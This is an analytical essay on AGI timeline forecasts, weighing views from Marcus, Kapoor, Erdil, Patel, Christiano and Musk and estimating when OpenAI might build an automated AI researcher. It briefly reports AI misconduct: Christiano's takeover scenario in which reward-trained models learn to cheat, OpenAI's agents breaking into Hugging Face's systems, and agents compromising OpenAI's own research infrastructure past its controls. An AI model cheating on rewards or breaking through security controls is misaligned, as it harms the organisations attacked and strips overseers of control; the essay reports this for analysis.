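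Their position is hard to refute because it allows a large exception. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. Their opponents predict just such a discontinuity. Narayanan also made a claim that is easier to refute, that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

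The commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right, so the lack of disruption puzzles him more, and he asks where the growth is.

Kapoor and his coauthors would say that organizations are slow to change, while Marcus would say that the systems aren't reliable enough. Comparing new companies with established ones is one way to tell these explanations apart. Companies that build everything around AI from the start should pull far ahead if old procedures are the main obstacle, but they will struggle too if the main obstacle is unreliable AI.

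### Erdil's median of 2040

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait for full automation. His median is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast in which he talks with Daniel Kokotajlo. But he also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Together, the two numbers imply that the yearly probability falls sharply after the first two years. A 20% chance over about two years is roughly 10 percentage points a year, while reaching 50% in 2040 takes another 30 points over about 12 years, or only 2.5 points a year. (This treats an intelligence explosion and full automation as the same event, which they aren't quite.) So although his median is 2040, he thinks AI research may take off soon, and that if it doesn't, the rest will probably take a long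 time.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what happens when AI improves its own software without getting more computing power. Suppose an improvement doubles how much research AI can do each month. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one, it arrives in 75% of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much, it arrives in 150% of the time, and progress slows down. Nobody has measured this ratio well for a lab that runs almost entirely on AI researchers. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence in a long acceleration, while Kokotajlo puts the probability of an explosion before 2029 at over 50%.

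Erdil's forecasts for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Researchers in 2016 expected robots to be able to fold laundry by 2022. Erdil used to put AGI several decades away, so his date has also moved earlier.

### Patel's change of mind

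In July 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In mathematics, current AI systems are very good at proving things, but there is little evidence that they can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mostly want a method that works, and they can look for one by trying thousands of combinations of existing ideas. He therefore argues that AI doesn't need a great theorist's imagination to improve AI.

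Patel also gives evidence that AI research is already speeding up, the strongest being METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled. He adds that the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. He also cites Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The spending figure is weak evidence of faster progress because it measures how much researchers used the agents, not what they achieved with them. The Claude figure depends on what counts as leading.

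In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel imagines AI compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that means six years of progress in one. METR's evidence suggests that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times, so the acceleration he expects is much larger than any yet measured.

A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that researchers first have to define a measure that a system can't game, and that doing so is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that a model's loss on text it hasn't seen is easy to check and has tracked general improvement well. He also suggested testing how fast AI masters an unfamiliar video game. These are good measures for parts of the job, but a company still has to decide which measure to trust when their results conflict.

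In his 2026 interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Patel recalled asking him three years earlier whether AI that could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson had said it would be another benchmark, and Patel now calls that answer wise and correct. Patel's new argument is better because he explains why research on AI should resemble mathematics, but he has already overestimated once how far mathematical ability carries over to other work.

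Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many of the recent revisions were overdue. The companies had been describing their faster internal progress for months, so METR's report should have surprised people less than it did.

### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback that made ChatGPT possible. In November, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could.

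He says any number is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base it on. His case rests on AI speeding up its own development while training rewards models for high scores in ways that teach some of them to cheat. The evidence that models cheat is much stronger than the evidence that cheating would grow into a takeover.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down, and put the risk of takeover over the same year closer to 10% than to 1%. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, the one-in-three forecast will get a Brier score of 0.11, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. It would therefore be wrong to call it a failed prophecy, since a forecast can be good even if the event doesn't happen.

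Christiano hasn't always expected AI to progress quickly. In a 2022 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he gave AI about an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. It won gold in July 2025. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano could have described nearly the same takeover scenario in 2016. That makes it unlikely that he invented the danger to suit the moment. It also means that recent events have mostly changed his dates, and that his picture of how a takeover would happen largely predates the systems it describes.

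### Musk's "end of next year"

Musk makes the boldest forecasts of anyone with a large audience, and he repeats them.

| When Musk said it | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | About the end of 2025 | Overstated |
| April 2024 | AI as a whole exceeds all people combined | About 2029 | Open |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |

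After the first of these forecasts, Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against Musk in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). In 2024 Marcus offered $1 million against the new date, and an investor raised that to $10 million (*$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). Marcus says Musk didn't respond to that offer or to another $1 million offer in 2026. This is weak evidence that Musk doubts his own forecasts, because winning or losing a few million dollars would matter little to him.

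Musk made the latest forecast in a reply to Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel, according to *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026). They were discussing how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Rauch had written that people were running out of things AI couldn't do.

Marcus says Musk simply moved the date from 2025 to 2027, while the podcast Sector M31 (2026) says he moved it to 2026 first. The forecasts for 2025 and 2027 aren't identical, since the later one leaves out physical work but covers every digital task. If they are close enough to compare, the predicted date moved 24 months in the 28 months between them. Adding a couple of years to adjust for this would give the end of 2029, but the 2024 forecast gives no reason to think the next delay will be the same length.

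Musk's 2024 prediction may have been wrong partly because he overestimated how fast AI hardware was growing. He said the amount coming online was increasing tenfold at least every nine months, which would mean at least a 167-fold increase over the 20 months to the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train leading models grew 3.6 times a year, or about eightfold over the same length of time. Hardware and training computation are different quantities, but their growth rates should not differ that much.

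Even people who expect AI to move fast give Musk's dates little weight. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that if Musk gives you a timeline, "it means nothing". They are right to discount his dates, but that isn't evidence that the event is far off. His date, the end of 2027, is close to those of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who give reasons that other people can check.

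### Where they really disagree

Patel and Marcus describe the AI of 2026 in similar terms. Patel says current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't be his video editor. The two disagree about whether AI that is superhuman at a few tasks with checkable results can soon produce AI that is good at the rest.

Some other disagreements are only about what to measure. Marcus answers Musk by noting that AI has barely affected the global economy. That is a good reply to Musk's claims about the economic value of robots, but a poor one to a forecast of what AI can do on a computer. Hanania and Kapoor avoid this mistake. A reader can consistently agree with Patel about capability in 2028 and with Kapoor about the economy in 2030.

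The most important factual disagreement is about open-ended work. Kapoor and his coauthors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on tasks that aren't. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports a similar result from a Berkeley benchmark, where agents completed about one in four assignments from working professionals. Its creators built the benchmark to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. The in-house data that Naam compared with METR's trend support the same conclusion.

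Patel could accept all of this and still be right if improving AI takes mostly checkable work. So the rejected papers matter more to his forecast than the failed office tasks. But a paper has to be original and persuasive, whereas a company would be happy with an unpublishable change that made training 5% cheaper.

### Who gains from which forecast

Marcus argues that technology executives face no penalty for making bold promises. Tesla's shares traded at nearly 400 times its yearly earnings in early 2026, a price that makes sense only if investors expect the company to become much bigger. Predicting that robots or AGI are far off would lower that price, but missing a predicted date seems to do little harm.

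Some people now make money from the pattern. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money* describes a man who has made over $36,000 by betting against Musk on a prediction market. One $10,000 bet returned only 10%, so the market price already implied about a 91% chance that he would win. After Musk called a bet on Tesla's robotaxi launch a "money-making opportunity", the odds of success roughly tripled to 40%, but the service opened to the public too late to count.

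People can also overpromise in good faith. In *The AI Illusion*, Roberto Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and other speech researchers said every year that natural conversation with machines was a few years away. Companies got funding based on these predictions, but the technology took nearly thirty more years. He now warns about an "illusion of autonomy". In his own tests of AI travel planning, a team of agents did no better than one agent with the same computing power.

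Critics have an audience to keep too. Marcus published an extract from his book in Fortune under the headline *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, and readers who bought the book for its doubts won't expect him to drop them. His suspicion sometimes goes too far. In September, Altman said that a year earlier he hadn't expected to be on a short path to superintelligence. Marcus called this a whopper because Altman had compared GPT-5 to someone with a PhD. But Altman could have believed that GPT-5 answered questions like someone with a PhD and still thought superintelligence was far away.

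A critic can also be badly wrong with few consequences. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu checks a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Kapoor and his coauthors have a smaller stake in their own position. In their essay, they say too few people work on their view of AI and announce a nonprofit they are starting to do that work.

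Campaigners want people to act, and an early date makes action more urgent. The AI Safety Foundation produced Christiano's lectures, and the host who introduced them begged listeners to get "off the sidelines". Christiano also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he said he was speaking only for himself, and his call to slow down doesn't obviously help OpenAI.

You can find a motive for any forecast if you try hard enough. Erdil works for a company that benefits from excitement about AI, which might make his late date look more trustworthy. But he also thinks it is too early to pause development, which suits the same company. A forecaster's motives are a good reason to check the numbers, but they don't show whether the numbers are wrong.

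### What would count against each view by the end of 2028

| View | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Marcus and Chollet: something basic is missing | The judges award Brundage the bet, or nobody can find new puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: change will be slow | A lab automates its research, and office employment falls sharply within a year |
| Erdil: full automation probably takes until about 2040 | AI research runs without people and keeps accelerating on a fixed supply of computing power |
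| Patel and Christiano: transformation within years | Nobody slows down, but people still choose the research directions and progress is only about twice its old speed |
| Musk: superhuman at anything digital | At the end of 2027, AI still can't replace a good video editor |

Musk's forecast is the easiest to refute because it allows for no uncertainty, so a single ordinary job is enough to prove it wrong. The other forecasts allow for some, so even a clear result should change a reader's mind less than it might seem. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Suppose Kokotajlo gives 60%. If no explosion happens, someone who trusts them equally today should put the chance that Erdil's model is the better one at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If one does happen, the chance that Kokotajlo's is better becomes 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

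A deliberate slowdown would make these forecasts harder to test. Patel's guests forecast what happens if companies keep going at full speed, and Christiano is trying to persuade companies to slow down. If he succeeds, superintelligence could fail to arrive by 2028 without this counting against his forecast. The speed of progress before the slowdown would then be the best remaining evidence.

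## How much the record should change confidence in a claim of imminent autonomy

Sceptics and enthusiasts draw opposite lessons from the record of AI forecasts, and both arguments are weaker than they sound once you put numbers on them. Sceptics say that forecasters have promised thinking machines since 1950, so the latest promises are probably wrong too. Enthusiasts say that AI has recently beaten one forecast after another, so even the boldest claims now deserve belief.

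### "They have always been wrong"

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out what you could infer about when AGI will arrive if you knew only that researchers began trying to build it in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and haven't managed it yet. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money.

Davidson treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Before counting any real years, he adds one imaginary success and *k* imaginary failures. The chance for the first year is then 1/(k + 1), and each real failure lowers it a little. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(k + n + 1). The chance that the next *m* years all fail is

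(k+n)/(k+n+1) × (k+n+1)/(k+n+2) × … × (k+n+m−1)/(k+n+m)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (k + n)/(k + n + m). So the chance of success within *m* years is

m ÷ (k + n + m)

Setting *k* to 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for situations where you know nothing except past results. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that this rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Ambitious projects almost never go that fast, so Davidson prefers a first-year chance of 1/300, which makes *k* 299. After 70 failed years, the chance of success within the next five is

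5 ÷ (299 + 70 + 5) = 1.3%

That looks like good news for the sceptics, but the 70 failures have very little to do with it:

| First-year chance | Chance within 5 years, as of 1956 | Chance within 5 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 83% | 6.6% |
| 1/100 | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.50% | 0.47% |

With Davidson's preferred value, 70 years without AGI lower the chance only from 1.6% to 1.3%, because someone who already expected AGI to take centuries learns almost nothing from its absence so far. The estimate falls sharply only for someone who started out extremely optimistic, and even that person ends up at 6.6%, the highest figure in the last column. So anyone who puts the chance near zero must have another reason, such as a belief that AGI is extraordinarily hard.

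The formula also gives a year in the 1960s the same weight as a year in the 2020s when it counts attempts. Davidson tried counting attempts by growth in research effort or computing power instead. Both were growing fast, so these measures place more attempts in the coming years. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. Combining them, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025.

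When people repeat a forecast of AGI every year, whatever the evidence, the forecast doesn't show that AGI is near, and its repeated failure doesn't show that AGI is far off. By 1902, every forecast of powered flight whose date had passed had also been wrong, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

### What the formula leaves out

The weakest part of the method is the first-year chance, which Davidson put at 1/300. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" with a sensible probability, and called the result "useless". Davidson based his figure on comparisons with other technologies, including eleven ambitious goals in science and engineering that took a median of 75 years. He describes all of these arguments as fairly weak.

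He has a better answer to the complaint that AI research isn't a series of independent attempts. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because the number of steps left is unknown in both kinds of model.

That ignorance is deliberate. Davidson asks what you should believe if you had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. You wouldn't know about ChatGPT or anything else AI can do. Davidson says the method isn't useful when better evidence is available, such as measurable progress toward the goal or clear signs that it is close. For example, nobody would use it to predict the release of an iPhone that Apple had already announced.

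In 2021, he thought the evidence he had left out made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were so far from AGI. In 2026, such evidence probably makes them too low. AI can now finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day. We would almost certainly see this if AGI were less than five years away. But the 70 years since Dartmouth contain fourteen five-year periods, and AI reached this level only in the last of them. So this evidence is perhaps fourteen times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. A 1.3% chance is odds of 5 to 369. Multiplying those odds by fourteen gives a rough estimate of 70 to 369, or 16%.

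The factor of fourteen is crude, and someone who thinks programming is weak evidence about other work would use a smaller number. You also can't multiply again for every other impressive result, because most come from the same improvements in the same models. But even one modest piece of direct evidence changes the estimate far more than 70 years of failure did.

### "They keep underestimating it"

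The enthusiasts' argument also fails, because forecasters who were too cautious about some things may be right about others, or wrong by any amount.

LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050, then 24 years away, for AGI if it comes this century. AI beat a top Go player in a fifth of the time Coulom had allowed, and if LEAP's experts are wrong by the same delay factor of 0.2, AGI would arrive in early 2031. The factor of 0.06 for famous mathematical problems would move the date to autumn 2027, while Kurzweil's 0.83 for the Turing test would move it only to 2046. The argument that forecasters always underestimate AI can therefore support dates as far apart as 2027 and 2046, depending on which past error one applies.

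The biggest underestimates were about work that a computer can check. Over the same period, Amodei predicted too early a date for AI writing nearly all code, and Musk's dates were too early for nearly everything. In Todd's scorecard, he found that most people had been too cautious but the heads of AI companies had been slightly too bold. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold were too optimistic about carbon capture in the same tournament.

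The record of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is a useful test of bold claims about the next year. Since 2018, the report has ended each edition with predictions for the following twelve months and graded them in the next. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions count as half.

| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses |
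|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The 2025 predictions had the fewest hits of any year. If recent progress had made bold claims generally reliable, they should have done unusually well. Ten predictions are too few to show a decline, and one, about opposition to data centers, counted as partial only because the 2026 edition came out before the November elections that would settle it. Still, knowing that AI will advance quickly doesn't seem to help much with predicting which events will happen within a year.

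The review describes its misses as mostly errors of "timing, more than direction". In 2023, for instance, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, which happened, but not within the year. Its forecasts about companies and products did best, scoring 75% when partly correct forecasts count as half. Those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%, but each of these two groups had only four forecasts.

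These scores need some care to interpret because the team grades itself, deliberately chooses unlikely events, and doesn't attach probabilities to them. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for events the team thought had a 30% chance and poor for events it thought had an 80% chance.

Forecasters have repeatedly given chances of 10% or less to things that AI then did, so a very low probability for something AI is already close to doing deserves suspicion.

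### How accurate technology forecasts usually are

Forecasters of other technologies also get dates wrong. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts about many technologies. Only the forecast's time horizon and method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

The study counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30% of the forecast period. A ten-year forecast, for example, had to come true between year seven and year thirteen, a delay factor between 0.7 and 1.3. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports these figures before presenting a much more favorable result of its own.

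Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten senior Army scientists judged how far each had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing and handling information scored higher (0.87) than forecasts about physical things such as weapons and vehicles (0.65).

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how they define success. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if only as a tested prototype. If a 1995 forecast said a technology would arrive in 2020 and it arrived in 2001, they would count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. So it seems much easier to predict that a technology will exist within a few decades than to predict when. Kott and Perconti also didn't count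 technologies that nobody had predicted, which makes the forecasters look better.

Fye and colleagues found a similar split, in which experts' predictions came true most often but quantitative methods were best at predicting the date. That is a good reason to take AI companies seriously when they say they can automate research, but to use measured trends to estimate when. It doesn't justify assuming that every trend is exponential. Luu found that the futurists who did well had detailed knowledge of their subject, whereas Kurzweil relied on exponential trends.

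The study also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. If that were true of AI companies' promises, about half of those that eventually came true would do so by the promised date. But none of the 18 expired promises about driverless cars on Brooks's list came true, so company promises probably deserve more skepticism than technology forecasts in general.

None of these percentages is precise enough to use as a probability. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed several such studies, including both of these, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Old forecasts rarely state a probability, and many are too vague to grade, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. There is also usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were skilled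 or the questions were easy.

### OpenAI's research intern

A recent claim from OpenAI shows how to apply this record. In a livestream in late October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set targets of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman called both dates plausible, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The targets have dates, but "plausible" isn't a probability, and in 2025 it wasn't clear what test either system would have to pass.

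OpenAI met the first target on time, by its own definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

There is good evidence that agents had become a normal part of research at the company. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Researchers were also asking each other for less help. People were posting less in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came.

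eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. The figure doesn't mean that agents did three times as much as people. If an agent's day were worth a tenth of a researcher's day, 3.1 agent days would add 31% to each researcher's output.

Other figures show how much direction the intern needs. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's agents completed jobs about 12 minutes long 80% of the time. These results are compatible with the definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but they are far from autonomy.

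So the first target has a delay factor of about 1, which should raise confidence in the second a little. It shows that OpenAI could judge its progress eleven months ahead, but the company was free to decide what "intern" meant after seeing what its agents could do.

### Stretching March 2028

Todd's rule is that developments company leaders predict within six months take six to 18 months, a delay factor of 1 to 3. OpenAI announced its March 2028 target 29 months in advance.

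| Delay factor | Months from October 2025 | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | March 2028 |
| 1.5 | 43.5 | Mid-2029 |
| 2 | 58 | August 2030 |
| 3 | 87 | January 2033 |

The range is only a starting point. Todd based his rule on short-term claims, and a delay that triples a six-month wait may not triple a 29-month one. At the pace ratios for *AI 2027*, 65% to 90%, the factor would be only 1.1 to 1.5. The range also leaves out early arrival, though Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues now expect an even more capable AI researcher in 2027. The system may also not exist by 2033. Simon's chess forecast took 3.9 times as long as he predicted to come true, and his forecast about all human work still hasn't.

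### Adjusting the range

The name "automated AI researcher" could describe different systems. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described it as an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. By September 2026, OpenAI was writing about an automated researcher that works under human supervision. A system that runs projects but needs a person to correct its course every few days might fit the second description but not the first.

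Loose wording alone can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. *The Calls We Got Right*, a page of the State of AI Report, lists as correct its prediction that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist. The paper passed the review threshold of a workshop, which is usually much easier to get into than the main conference, and its makers then withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

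A stricter test would be whether AI working without human guidance can complete a research project that takes a person a month, from choosing the approach to reporting the result, at least half the time. The remaining adjustments use this test.

**Task type.** Much of AI research is easy to check, which favors an early date, given AI's progress in mathematics. But when AI can do a whole project depends on the part that improves most slowly. A project includes deciding what is worth trying and when to give up, and the evidence that AI can make those decisions is the weakest. Agents at OpenAI do little high-level planning, and the public models that METR tested couldn't design a useful evaluation.

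**Reliability.** OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more reliable its agents must become to finish a month-long project without steering. If they get through half of all day-long tasks unaided, and the project is 20 such days in a row, their chance of finishing it unaided is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. For an even chance, they would need to get through 96.6% of days unaided, since 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5. The rate at which they need steering would therefore have to fall to a twentieth of its present level, which takes log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 halvings.

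If each halving takes as long as a doubling of METR's time horizon, the dates depend on which of METR's trends continues:

| Time per halving | Half of month-long projects need no steering | Four in five need no steering |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | September 2027 | February 2028 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | March 2028 | October 2028 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | End of 2028 | November 2029 |

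OpenAI's target falls in the middle of the table, so it isn't fanciful, but most of the simplifications make these dates too early. The starting figure of 50% excludes tasks that failed outright, and it comes from tasks that researchers thought suitable for an agent. METR's trend is based on tidy tasks, and OpenAI's in-house horizon grew more slowly than that trend from June to October. Interventions have the opposite effect, because researchers sometimes step in when they have changed their minds or want to save time, and the agent might have managed without them.

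OpenAI announced the targets together with a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Investors will fund that more readily if they expect AI to start doing research soon. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) adds that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result publicly. This is a reason to discount the announcement, but there is much less reason to discount the data, because a company that only wanted to impress people would have left out how often its agents need help.

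OpenAI might also miss the date because it chooses to slow down for safety. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and then tightened security. Such pauses may slow research less than expected. When restrictions in August cut the computing power going to one class of models by 59%, about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A longer pause, or one that covered every model, would have a larger effect.

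Combining this evidence requires judgment. For the strict test, reasonable estimates are about 35% by March 2028, 65% by August 2030 and 85% by January 2033, assuming nobody deliberately stops the work. The first estimate is below 50% because company dates usually slip and unsupervised judgment has improved least. It isn't much lower because the first target was met on time and the measured trends come close to the second. Someone who trusts METR's fastest trend could defend 50% by March 2028, or 20% if they gave more weight to OpenAI's in-house data. The chance that OpenAI *announces* an automated researcher by then is much higher, perhaps 75%, since the company will again choose the definition.

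### Preparing too early and too late

Whether 35% is high or low depends on what you would do about it. A precaution is worth taking if the chance of needing it times the loss it would prevent is greater than its cost. The loss has to be at least 75 times the cost if the chance is 1.3%, the estimate based on past failure alone, but three times is enough if the chance is 35%. The sceptics' argument can therefore lead to bad decisions even if they turn out to be right about the date.

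Kott and Perconti argue that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as predicting one that never comes, because a country caught unprepared may face "a catastrophic surprise" from an adversary. They didn't measure the harm from either error, and the two are rarely equally harmful. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists shows how much harm preparing too early can do, since following it would have left hospitals short of doctors for years. OpenAI acted too late in July, when it strengthened the controls on its agents only after they had broken through the old ones, and it had to shut down part of its training system to do so.

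Some precautions also take a long time to set up. If a government needs two years to hire and train people who can inspect autonomous AI systems, it had to begin in March 2026 to be ready by March 2028. If the systems don't arrive until January 2033, it will have paid those inspectors for nearly five years before they were needed. That would waste money, but the government could notice the waste and cut the budget, whereas it couldn't make up the lost time if it started too late.

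It therefore makes sense to act early when a decision is easy to reverse and to wait for stronger evidence when it isn't. A company can spend very little money to test agents on its own work every few months and record how often someone has to step in. If it stops hiring junior staff because it expects autonomous AI by 2028, and the date slips to 2033, it will be missing five years of junior hires and won't be able to quickly replace the experience they would have gained.
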